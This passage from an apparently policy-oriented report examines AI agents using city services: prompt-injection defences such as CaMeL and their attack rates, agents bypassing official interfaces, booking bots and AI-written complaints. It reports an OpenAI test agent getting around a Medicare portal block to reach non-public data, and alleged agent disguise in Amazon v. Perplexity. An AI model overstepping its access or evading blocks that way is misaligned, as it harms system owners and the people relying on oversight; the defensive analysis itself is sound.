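    "Tell the resident whether the city knows about this",
    [complaint.text, related]
)

set_category(complaint.id, category)
send_reply(complaint.email, reply)
```

Ordinary software runs the program. The planner can refer to `complaint.text` without seeing its contents. Planted text can't add a step that searches every case in the city, because the program is already fixed and the reader can't make calls.

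But planted text can still change the reader's answers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which the reader copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. The same could happen here, because the reader has read both the complaint and the related cases when it writes `reply`.

### Tracking where each value came from

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and other researchers introduced in 2025, adds a check on the data itself. Its software attaches tags to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. In the complaint example, this would work as follows:

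1. The software tags `complaint` as coming from the public form.
2. It tags `related` as coming from the case database, with housing staff as the only permitted readers.
3. The reader uses both to write `reply`, so the software gives `reply` both sets of tags. Only housing staff may read it.
4. Before sending the reply, the software compares the recipient with the permitted readers. The complainant isn't a member of the housing staff, so the software refuses.

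Code makes this decision without interpreting the text, so an attacker can't talk it into a different answer.

The same rule also blocks a reply the city wanted to send, telling complainants whether it already knew about a problem, because that fact comes from the restricted cases. Staff could write an exception that lets through a single yes or no in a fixed sentence. This would reveal something about the address, but no names or details. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that such systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers need to examine these relaxations in particular.

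The tracking can also miss leaks if its tags follow only the data. Suppose the program sends one of two standard letters depending on whether a confidential case exists. Neither letter contains private text, but the choice of letter reveals whether there is a case. CaMeL has a stricter mode meant to catch this. Planted text can also influence which of the permitted steps the program takes, for example by getting a complaint classified as urgent. A person could do much the same by lying on the form, so the city still needs someone to check before it does anything drastic.

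CaMeL gives Ana less protection against the reminder tool. Its planner has to read tool descriptions, which Peters-Gill and colleagues count as trusted, so a dishonest description could influence the plan. The tags might still prevent the leak if a rule allowed only Ana and the city to receive her permit data. The assistant's developer would have to set that rule and decide which tools to trust.

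Passing work between agents creates another gap. In the test with the job applicants, one agent put text from the database into its instructions to the next agent, whose planner treated everything in those instructions as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and preventing a tool's output from entering the instructions. On a version of AgentDojo with several cooperating agents, the average attack rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the fix. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

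The fix, keeping instructions and data apart, requires control over the software on both sides. When Ana's assistant sends a message to her city's permit agent through A2A, the city doesn't control the assistant and can't verify that it kept the two apart. The city should treat the whole message as untrusted and let the permit agent do only what Ana may do herself.

### Attack rates for 2026 models

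The most useful recent comparison uses a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. Anthropic published the results in July 2026 in the system card (a safety report) for its model Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
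| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison, and its models rank differently in another of its tests, which measured 0.93% for Sonnet 5, 3.70% for Opus 5 and 29.7% for Mythos 5 with safeguards off and extended thinking on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 scored zero across 129 browser scenarios. A city that builds its own agent on one of these models may not get the safeguards that come with the developer's products, so such results may not apply to its agent.

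Gray Swan also ran a public competition, with AI companies and government institutes in the UK and US, in which people wrote the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. To count as a success, an attack usually had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attackers would usually have less information than the participants, who could see the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for.

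A good score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that an agent will resist an attacker who keeps trying. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, even without CaMeL, but it failed about a fifth of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Cities will also find it hard to compare suppliers. According to a 2026 VentureBeat comparison, Anthropic published rates for repeated attempts, OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks, and Google published no injection results. A city could instead require a supplier to test the agent on the city's own form.

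### Five hundred attempts on a public form

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can become likely to succeed when repeated. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, an attacker who tries 500 times has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, chance of succeeding at least once.

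| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 500 | At least one success in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 39% |

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives older results from Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because the 4.7% average combines situations where attacks succeed quickly with others where they almost never do.

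The same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate had reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A published average therefore can't show whether a city's complaint form is an easy target or a hard one.

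These rates apply to attacks, not ordinary complaints, so a city that receives 5,000 honest complaints hasn't faced 5,000 chances of a leak. But one person with a simple program could submit 500 complaints in an afternoon under different names. Limiting submissions would slow this down, but it wouldn't stop someone from practising on their own copy of the same kind of agent and submitting only the text that worked. Replies also help an attacker by showing which attempts succeeded. The city should assume that an attack will eventually mislead the model, and it should limit the harm the agent can do when that happens.

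### What strict separation costs

The main objection to systems like CaMeL is that they limit an agent's ability to change course in response to what it reads, which is largely why agents are useful. If Ana asks her assistant to open a letter from the registry and do whatever it requires, the necessary steps are in the letter, which the planner isn't allowed to read. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the dual-LLM pattern may offer no solution for such tasks.

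Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents carry out together. Using CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating instructions from data between agents reduced the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

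Most failures happened because the planner had committed to a program before seeing the data. In some runs, an agent couldn't find the requested records and returned similar ones for a different machine or period, and the program treated them as correct. In a city, a similar error would be checking the wrong building's cases. The researchers also had to describe the format of every tool's reply beforehand, though a city would need to do this only once for each tool.

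A loss of 13 points is a lot for a general assistant, and developers may reasonably reserve strict separation for tasks that involve private data or write actions. The loss should be smaller for sorting complaints, because the steps are nearly the same every time. City staff could write and test the program themselves, so there would be no planner for an attacker to mislead. A language model would only choose the category, and a person would handle anything unusual. The agent could no longer investigate strange complaints by itself, but that seems reasonable when anyone can write to the form and the agent can open other people's records.

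## Agents that go around the interface

The controls described so far affect only agents that use the city's official interface. Many assistants can also operate a web browser. If Ana asks hers for a registry appointment, it can open the registry's public website, choose a slot and type in her name without calling any of the city's tools. Neither the MCP server nor the gateway in front of it receives that request.

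An agent might bypass standard interfaces because the city offers none for the task, or it might ignore one that exists. More seriously, it might enter a system without permission. A missing interface is probably the most common reason for now, since no city yet appears to let residents' agents book or pay through an MCP server. Rodriguez Alvarez writes that agents by default scrape government pages and guess the rest.

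### When there is no interface

*RADAR* (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), a July preprint from the World Bank, is the broadest test of how well this improvisation works. It compares how well chatbots describe public services in 166 countries with how far browser agents get towards using one.

They measured description by asking four chatbots about 20 services, such as renewing a driving licence. Two language models scored the answers from 0 to 10 on use of official sources, practical detail, completeness and honesty about uncertainty. They measured reach by having agents search in each country's main language for the official website, then get as close as possible to ordering a copy of a birth certificate, stopping where the site required a login. Some agents read the code of each page and others worked from screenshots. Each agent then scored the site from 0 to 10 on criteria such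 as how easy it was to navigate and whether it blocked software.

Description scores were higher than reach scores in every country, by an average of 2.37 points. The gap ranged from 0.49 points in Côte d'Ivoire to 5.12 in Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and it was no smaller in rich countries than in poor ones. The average gap means little by itself because, as Jordan and colleagues acknowledge, the two scores measure different things in different ways. The consistent direction of the gap is more informative, although in Estonia reach scores higher than description if one counts only the better of the two kinds of agent.

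Some of these results are about local government. In the Netherlands, for example, municipalities issue birth certificates, so the agents were using a municipal website. Machine-readable access scored zero in 84% of observations, so the agents usually had to rely on pages designed for people.

The agents did not try to get past CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software) or limits on the rate of requests. If a portal actively rejected the agents, Jordan and colleagues recorded it as "blocked" and kept the result. If a server was down or a tool failed, they recorded the portal as "inaccessible" and treated the result as missing. A city that runs its own test should keep the same distinction, because it can change its settings to remove a block. Residents may never learn that a portal blocked their agent. Ana's assistant might report only that it couldn't finish the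 booking, and she could conclude that the registry had no appointments left.

Blocks can also be useful, because government sites attract people who try stolen passwords in bulk, copy whole databases or flood a server with requests. Jordan and colleagues deliberately didn't score whether a barrier is desirable, so a low score shows that agents had trouble, but not whether the government should do anything about it. Their advice to remove obstacles covers information such as fees, opening hours and eligibility rules, but not sign-in, payment and identity checks, where an obstacle may be appropriate. For Ana's city, that would mean making the parking rules easy for any agent to read while leaving the payment page hard to automate.

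The study has two main weaknesses. It tested only one service per country, and a good birth certificate page is little evidence that parking permits are handled as well. The agents also graded the sites they had just used. In early trials they gave scores of 9 or 10 to sites where their own logs showed serious failures, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to require evidence for high scores and had a second model review about 15% of the runs. Generous grading would have narrowed the gap between sites, so it is not an obvious explanation for that gap. A more likely source of distortion is that every run came from a single US cloud region. A site that blocks foreign or data-centre traffic would have looked worse to these agents than to an agent running on a resident's laptop.

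### When the agent ignores an interface

An agent may browse a city's website even when the city has a working MCP server. The agent's developer may not know that the server exists, since agents have no standard way to find one. The server may cover streetlights but not the registry, or require a sign-in that the user hasn't set up. An operator may also avoid the server deliberately, because an official interface limits calls, records who made them and leaves out some data. It's unclear how often agents bypass government interfaces, or which reasons are most common.

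If a resident's AI assistant renews her permit on the city's website while she is signed in, the limits that an access token would set don't apply, and the city can't tell the assistant's actions from hers.

The mundane reasons for going around the interface are easy to address. The city could list the server's address on the web pages that agents already visit. Jordan and colleagues suggest trying `llms.txt`, a file that directs language models to a site's authoritative content. Such a file helps only agents whose developers want to find the official route.

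### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government statistics portal without permission. Researchers normally use the portal to look up aggregate figures on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme run by the agency Services Australia. As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicines, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

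An OpenAI agent began with routine access to statistics on Australia's Medicare web portal. When the portal blocked its access to certain information, the agent got around the block, according to Australian ministers in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, some of which were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to be involved, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

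Most of the dates below come from emails and text messages that the government released in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out these messages in order.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the US) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after reviewing past test and training runs |
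| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises and announces an Australian task force |
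| October | An OpenAI executive appears before a parliamentary committee in Sydney |
| 10 November | The government accepts the recommendations of an urgent review |

The government appears to have learned of the entry only from OpenAI's email, 83 days after it happened. OpenAI said it spent the four weeks between discovering the entry and reporting it "validating and investigating the facts". Albanese called both the delay and the choice of a public inbox unacceptable. The government was responsible for part of the delay, since the news took another nine days to get from that inbox to his office.

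At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company's response had fallen short, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). He said that OpenAI now monitored its models live during tests, which had allowed it to notify New South Wales of another case of improper access within 48 hours. Dave Orr of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of its own records and found nothing similar on Australian sites.

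The review made 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of such incidents and a possible criminal offence, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Cities should be careful about generalising from this case. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the portal was old. Ana's assistant would probably have stopped at the refusal. But many cities also have old systems, and they can't choose which companies' test agents reach those systems.

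### Blocking and signing

A website's operator can use a file called `robots.txt` to list pages that automated visitors should leave alone, but compliance is voluntary. To enforce a limit, the operator or a company that filters the site's traffic looks for signs of automation, such as hundreds of requests from one address, a connection from a data centre, or mouse movements that no person would make. It can then slow the visitor down, show a CAPTCHA or refuse the request.

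These signs are unreliable. Assistants that run in a developer's data centre may share a few addresses, so a limit on each address could shut out thousands of residents. An assistant that runs in Ana's own browser uses her address and her signed-in session, so the site may not be able to tell it from her. Jordan and colleagues therefore recommend slowing heavy users instead of blocking all software, and issuing challenges in response to suspicious behaviour, whether or not the visitor is automated. They also suggest that sites could let in known agents by name.

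Letting in an agent by name is safe only if others can't use the name. A browser tells each website what it is in a line of text, and any program can send the same line. Web Bot Auth, a proposal under development at the IETF, replaces this claim with a cryptographic signature:

1. The assistant's developer creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one on its web domain.
2. When the assistant requests a page, the developer's software signs part of the request with the private key. The signature covers the address of the city's website and expires after a short time, so a thief can't use it on another site or much later.
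3. The request states which key signed it and where to find the public one.
4. The city's website fetches the public key, checks the signature and applies whatever rule the city has set for that developer.

The city could then allow Ana's assistant 30 pages a minute and an unknown program five, and it would have someone to contact if the assistant caused problems. The signature does not show that the assistant is acting for Ana or that she agreed to anything, so it can't replace the official interface's sign-in sequence. Signatures also suit agents that run in a data centre better than those on a laptop, because a private key copied to every customer's computer would soon leak.

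A missing signature is weak evidence that a request came from an agent, since Ana's ordinary browser doesn't sign its requests either. Developers will sign their agents' requests only if signing gets them better treatment. If a city blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers will learn to leave the requests unsigned.

### Terms of use and Amazon's case against Perplexity

A website's terms of use can forbid agents. This gives the owner grounds to close an account or sue, but it doesn't block any requests. Amazon has sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI agent that can sign in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. The question in the case is how far the law supports an owner who refuses an agent that the customer wants.

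Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of ignoring requests to stop and of disguising its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western US, held in that 2016 case that a platform may shut out a third party even when users have given that party their passwords.

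In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon Wins US Court Order Blocking Perplexity's AI Shopping Bots*.

The Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. It held that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon, the customer is accessing Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win under either law. Judge Milan Smith added that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". On 10 September, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity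 and left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, which shifted its emphasis from hacking law to contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had started blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate conditions its customers have accepted. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords.

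The lawsuit is still open. On 1 December, the district judge dismissed part of the amended complaint but let claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026).

A city in the western US probably can't rely on the CFAA to keep out an assistant that a resident has sent. The question is more open elsewhere, because the ruling doesn't bind courts in other regions. The ruling doesn't require websites to admit agents, and seven weeks after it, Amazon was blocking Muse. The ruling's reasoning would be much harder to apply to something like the Medicare incident, where OpenAI was running the agent for its own purposes and not for an outside customer.

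Terms of use are a weaker tool for a city than for a shop. Someone who looks up tomorrow's parking rules hasn't agreed to any conditions. Amazon can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, but a city still has to issue a permit to any resident entitled to one.

### Whether a good interface draws agents away

The argument that it does rests on convenience. The developer of Ana's assistant wants her errands to succeed, and websites are a poor way to do them. The GSA's tests showed how much better a model can do with an MCP server. Jordan and colleagues add that script-heavy pages cost agents more to read and time out more often. Cities also lack one of the reasons shops have for keeping agents away, because a registry shows no advertisements. Perplexity argued that Amazon objects to agents because they don't look at advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses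 US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

A city could check whether agents switch from its website to a standard interface by comparing automated traffic on the website before and after the interface opens. The existing government servers that Jordan and colleagues cite, from the US Government Publishing Office and India's statistics ministry, only retrieve information, so they can't show whether agents would stop using a website's booking page.

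A convenient interface won't stop an operator from going around it to get something it doesn't provide. Someone collecting residents' addresses will avoid a server that requires a token and returns one record at a time. If Amazon's account of Comet is right, even a well-known company with paying customers may hide its agent when identifying it would get it blocked. The Medicare agent is an even harder case, because it started with the access the portal offered and went further only after a refusal. A better interface would still have had to refuse it the same non-public data.

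The interface still seems worth building, since most residents' assistants have no reason to avoid it. It also makes tougher checks on automated visits to the city's website easier to justify. Once Ana's assistant can renew her permit through a tool, it no longer needs the renewal page, so the city can add those checks there as long as people can still use the page.

The city shouldn't rely on the interface to stop anyone who bypasses it. If the registry allows one appointment per person, the calendar has to enforce that rule, because a limit in the MCP server wouldn't apply to a booking made on the website. Old systems need attention for the same reason. After the Medicare incident, the Australian minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, asked for the portal's data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected open data platform. A city could likewise move data off its old portals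 before an agent finds them.

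## Many agents competing for the same city service

Even with a limit of one appointment per person, a registry can have fewer appointments than residents who want them. Until now, who gets a place has often depended on effort. *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), by mySociety, a UK charity that builds civic websites, calls this rationing through friction. For example, some people who would like to object to a planning application or write to their representatives don't, because it takes time or expertise.

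Agents remove most of that effort. A columnist in Computer Weekly wrote that appealing a council tax band with AI takes one click and costs about 12p. Even a modest saving of effort can raise demand. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) cites earlier research in which an app for requesting city services in Boston increased reports by 33%. Each extra request may be legitimate, but governments design services for an expected level of use, as TNO's *When AI floods government services* points out, and enough permitted requests can overload them.

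A city can run short of server capacity, staff attention or the service itself. Server capacity is usually the cheapest to expand. Staff attention is harder to expand, because somebody has to read each complaint and councils don't receive more money when complaints rise. The amount of service available may not change for months if, for example, the registry has a limited number of clerks. Expanding one can put more pressure on another, since a faster website lets agents file more complaints for the same staff to read.

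### Five thousand requests a second

Suppose the registry is about to release 200 appointments and 10,000 residents want one. Each has an assistant that checks the calendar every two seconds. Before the release, the assistants together send 5,000 requests a second, or 18 million an hour. If the same residents checked the page by hand five times a day, they would send less than one request a second on average.

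The simplest remedy is a quota, a cap on how many requests the gateway accepts from each caller in a given time. One check a minute would bring the traffic down to about 167 requests a second. Each refusal should also include a time to retry, because otherwise the assistant may try again immediately. Web servers have a standard reply for this, with the code 429 ("Too Many Requests") and a header that can give the number of seconds to wait. If all the assistants wait exactly 60 seconds, they return together, so each wait should include a random delay.

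Assistants make most of these checks only because they have no other way to learn that a place is free. The city could let Ana's assistant register once and then notify it, or her, when the registry releases appointments. That would take 10,000 messages instead of millions of checks. But 10,000 assistants would then respond within seconds of each other.

A virtual waiting room can keep the website up during that rush by letting, say, 50 callers a second through to the calendar, but the registry still has only 200 appointments for 10,000 people. If the waiting room admits callers in order of arrival, the fastest still get the appointments. It can instead run a lottery by shuffling everyone who arrived before opening time.

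### When a reseller joins in

Now a reseller adds 1,000 agents that check as often as everyone else's. If the registry gives appointments to whoever asks first, a caller's share of the appointments is roughly its share of the requests. The reseller sends 1,000 of every 11,000 requests, so it can expect about 9% of the appointments, or 18. Ana's chance of getting one falls from 2% to 1.8%.

The reseller's agents would probably check more often than the residents' assistants. If they check five times a second, they send 5,000 requests a second, as many as all the residents' assistants combined, and the reseller can expect to get about half the places.

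An identity check at the counter doesn't necessarily stop people from reselling appointments. *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes how resellers get round it. They book places under invented names, find a customer, cancel the booking and immediately rebook the place in the customer's name. The customer's identification then matches the booking.

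The city could change the rules in several ways, each of which puts a different group at a disadvantage.

| Rule | What it fixes | What a reseller can still do | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on each agent | Heavy traffic and the advantage of checking more often | Start more agents | Library visitors, if the city counts everyone on one network as one caller |
| One place per verified person | Bookings under invented names | Sell speed to real residents and book in their names | People who can't verify their identity, and people who book for others |
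| A daily lottery among verified people | The advantage of speed | Very little | People who need an appointment urgently |
| A price | Resale, if the price is close to what people would pay a reseller | Resell if the price is lower than that | People who can't afford it |

### Why limits on agents fail

Starting another agent costs almost nothing. The reseller can expect half the places with 10,000 agents and 90% with 90,000, even if every agent obeys the limit. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party pretends to be many.

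The attack is profitable if an identity costs less than the reseller can expect to earn from it. If each appointment resells for $50, the 200 places are worth $10,000, or about 91 cents for each of the 11,000 callers. An e-mail address costs less than that, so requiring one won't keep the reseller out, but a working phone number may cost enough to do so. Hakimov and colleagues report prices of up to $500 for appointments at German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. At that price the reseller would earn about $9 per identity, and the registry would need a stronger check.

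A digital identity, where residents have one, lets the city count people instead of agents. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding it to the most exposed services for this reason. But a limit per person also blocks people with good reasons to make several bookings, such as a social worker booking for a dozen clients. The city would have to count each booking against the client rather than the social worker, which requires the register of representatives that Ana needs for her father.

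### Lotteries and prices

A limit per person doesn't remove the advantage of speed. As long as the reseller's software is faster than Ana's assistant, she has a reason to pay it to book in her own name. Hakimov and colleagues propose a system that removes this reason:

1. The office collects applications for a fixed period, such as one day.
2. In the evening, it allocates all the open places, by lottery if there are too many applicants.
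3. If someone cancels, the place goes into the next day's draw, so a reseller can't move it from an invented name to a customer's.

Ana's application now has the same 2% chance whether she or a reseller submits it, so she gains nothing by paying one. In laboratory experiments, participants who played resellers made steady profits only when the system was first come, first served and demand was high. Under the lottery, fewer than 20% entered the market in the final round, and resellers made no profit. These results are good evidence that the lottery changes the incentives as intended, but weaker evidence about a real registry, where resellers have more time to look for loopholes.

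The lottery also depends on checking identity. According to the American Economic Association, it probably won't work where staff can't check identification when people arrive, as at a large concert. The registry should also check identity when people apply. Otherwise someone could enter thousands of invented names and leave the places empty, even if they couldn't sell them.

A lottery treats a resident who needs a birth certificate by Monday the same as one who could wait until spring. The registry could reserve some places for urgent cases, but staff would then have to decide what counts as urgent, and assistants would soon learn which reasons get a resident one of those places.

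Charging for places takes away the reseller's margin. If people would pay $50 for a place and the registry charges $50, nobody can profit by reselling it. The places then go to residents who can pay, which is hard to defend for a certificate that the law may require them to have. A refundable deposit is milder. A deposit of $20 per booking would tie up $20,000 of the reseller's money for 1,000 bookings and discourage people from missing appointments. It would still exclude some residents who have no bank card or can't spare $20.

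### What happened with driving tests

The best-documented precedent is the British driving test, where resellers used bots to book available slots. These bots were scripts that repeat a fixed task, not AI agents. The average wait for a test rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). In a survey by the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), around 31% of respondents had used a third party to book, and some had paid up to £500 for a test that normally costs £62.

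Driving tests, booking system capacity and staff time all ran short. Tests were already scarce because the agency, by its own estimate, couldn't provide 1.1 million of them during the pandemic, and it has struggled to keep examiners. Bots then strained the booking system, which was almost 18 years old. Anti-bot software worked at first, but web traffic grew fivefold between September 2024 and September 2025. Staff also had to investigate abuse. They found that some learners' licence details were being used to book and swap tests far more often than normal use would explain, and the agency closed 880 business accounts in nine months.

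Charging the full cost of a test wouldn't have solved the problem. The National Audit Office puts that cost at about £86, which would still have left a large margin for anyone reselling at £500.

The agency instead made places harder to transfer. Under the rules in DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026), learners must book their tests themselves from 12 May 2026. They may change a booking twice, down from six times, and since June they may move it only to one of the three nearest test centres. DVSA's later update, *New driving test booking rules*, reports that the agency had suspended 1,178 licence numbers from online booking after its monitoring found unusual activity. It had also suspended seven business accounts and reported apps to Apple and Google. Suspended learners can still book by phone.

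These rules also restrict honest users. Driving instructors can no longer book for their pupils. The terms ban all bots and automated searching, which appears to include a learner's own AI assistant looking for one test. A city that copied this approach for registry appointments would stop some resellers, but also Ana's assistant.

City offices have had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Hakimov and colleagues describe a student-run start-up in Berlin that sold appointments at the city's public offices. After legal action against it failed, the authorities added appointments and threatened the founders, who stopped selling for a time. In Dublin, scalping caused an immigration service's new booking system to collapse. The sellers in both cities also used bots, which shows that scarce appointments and a fast program are enough for resale.

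### Complaints and objections that staff have to read

Agents don't yet appear to be booking city appointments in large numbers. The AI-related surges that officials report mostly consist of text that a chatbot wrote and a person sent. Schmitz and colleagues collected 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable sources linked a rise in the number or complexity of requests to the public's use of AI. In 87% of them, the cause was easily produced, legally sophisticated text. They found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites by themselves.

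That finding may partly reflect what officials can notice. A 40-page complaint with invented case law is easy to spot, but an agent filling in a short booking form may look like a person. The dataset also can't show how much of any increase AI caused. Only 25 cases include figures over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed.

The clearest figures on volume are for planning objections. An AI-driven campaign generated at least 1,588 objections to one application in Manchester in 2025, according to Peters's *Drowning in AI tide*. *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, by longwall, reports that one Midlands resident sent more than 500 e-mails about another application, all apparently written with AI. They included a 160-page critique of a 35-page transport statement. Companies also sell AI-written objections. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam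 planning* describes one company that charges £45 and another that charges £99.

Murray's *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* describes a case in which the head of a property company used AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven in the names of invented neighbours. A planning lawyer became suspicious and ran the letters through an AI detector, and police then traced the network addresses to the sender, who pleaded guilty. The court gave him a 12-month conditional discharge and ordered him to pay £85 plus a £26 surcharge. The network addresses were probably the stronger evidence, since Shakespeare Martineau's *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026) warns that detectors are unreliable and may be unfair to multilingual, disabled or neurodivergent people.

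Measurements of complaints to councils are less precise. Newport's council leader reported a 90% rise in valid complaints that the council believed were AI-assisted and a 77% rise in invalid ones (Thomas, *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload*). These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing the underlying numbers or how the council identified AI use, but they suggest that AI is helping people with real grievances at least as much as people without them.

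Bevins's *AI complaints 'overwhelming'* reports that Dorset Council received 2,400 complaints in 2025/26, up from under 800 five years earlier. One officer spends all their time entering them into the council's system. AI can't fully explain the increase, because the comparison starts before chatbots were widely available, when the pandemic may have kept complaints unusually low. Across England, the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* recorded 27,625 complaints in 2025/26, up 33% in a year, but that total doesn't separate complaints written with AI from the rest.

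The best survey of AI-written complaints comes from American schools. Prothero (2025), in *Schools Are Fielding Complaints Generated by AI. How You Can Tell*, reports that 6% of educators were certain they had received one and another 10% suspected it. Among district leaders, who handle more complaints, each figure was 19%. One superintendent estimated that a complaint that once took 15 minutes of staff time could now take three to four hours. If that is typical, even a modest share of AI-written complaints could take up much of an office's day.

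### What reduces the reading

Schmitz and colleagues distinguish surges in the number of requests from surges in their complexity. Rate limits mostly help with the first and do little about a single 200-page complaint. To handle surges in complexity, the city has to change what it accepts.

Dorset's audit committee backed a plan to take complaints only through an online form, so that staff can identify and answer the main points. The council will still accept complaints by other routes, including the phone, from people who can't use the form. Peters reports that other councils are considering word limits or asking residents to explain the problem aloud. A word limit seems the fairest of these, because people can still use AI as long as the result is short.

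*Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations*, from England's Local Government Association, unusually addresses its advice on drafting accurate comments to the AI systems themselves. This approach is easy to try, but it depends on the systems finding the advice and following it.

Councils can also use AI to read AI-written submissions. In a quarter of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, governments responded by introducing AI tools, usually for one step such as analysing comments. A summary can save staff hours, but it can omit an important sentence. A tool that reads public submissions is also vulnerable to the planted instructions discussed earlier, so it shouldn't decide complaints.

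Cities should give less weight to the number of submissions they receive. mySociety warns against treating that number as a measure of how strongly people feel, because AI is making it steadily less reliable. A planning officer can group 500 e-mails from one resident and treat them as one person's view, but can't easily do so when the e-mails are sent under the names of 500 invented neighbours. This is another reason to check identity where numbers matter.

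Some requests can reduce the number of later ones. If the city publishes open streetlight reports, Ana's assistant can see that a neighbour has already reported the lamp and doesn't need to file another report. mySociety uses the same idea on FixMyStreet, its website for reporting local problems. This works when one answer serves many people, but not for appointments.

### Residents with and without agents

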